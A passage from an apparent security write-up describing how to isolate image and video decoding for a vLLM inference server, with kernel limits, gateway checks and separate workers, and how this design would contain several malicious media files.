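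A hostile worker can ignore any limit in its own code, such as the number of frames decoded. The kernel therefore enforces the memory limit and blocks network access, and the gateway stops workers that run too long and checks the size of the array. In vLLM, the operator can lower `VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` to 4,194,304, since the gateway never sends a picture larger than 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

With this design, FFmpeg would reject the JPEG 2000 video from the vLLM attack because the worker's build has no decoder for it. The lossless JPEG could still cause an overflow, but only in a worker that handles one upload and can't start a command. The animated PNG would hit the memory limit, and only its sender would get an error. An attacker who exploits flaws in both a decoder and the kernel could still escape the worker, so the operator has to keep both updated.

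A hospital that wanted to send X-rays to the model would need other formats and probably larger images. Giving those files their own workers, with a separate build and separate limits, would be safer than loosening the rules for every upload.
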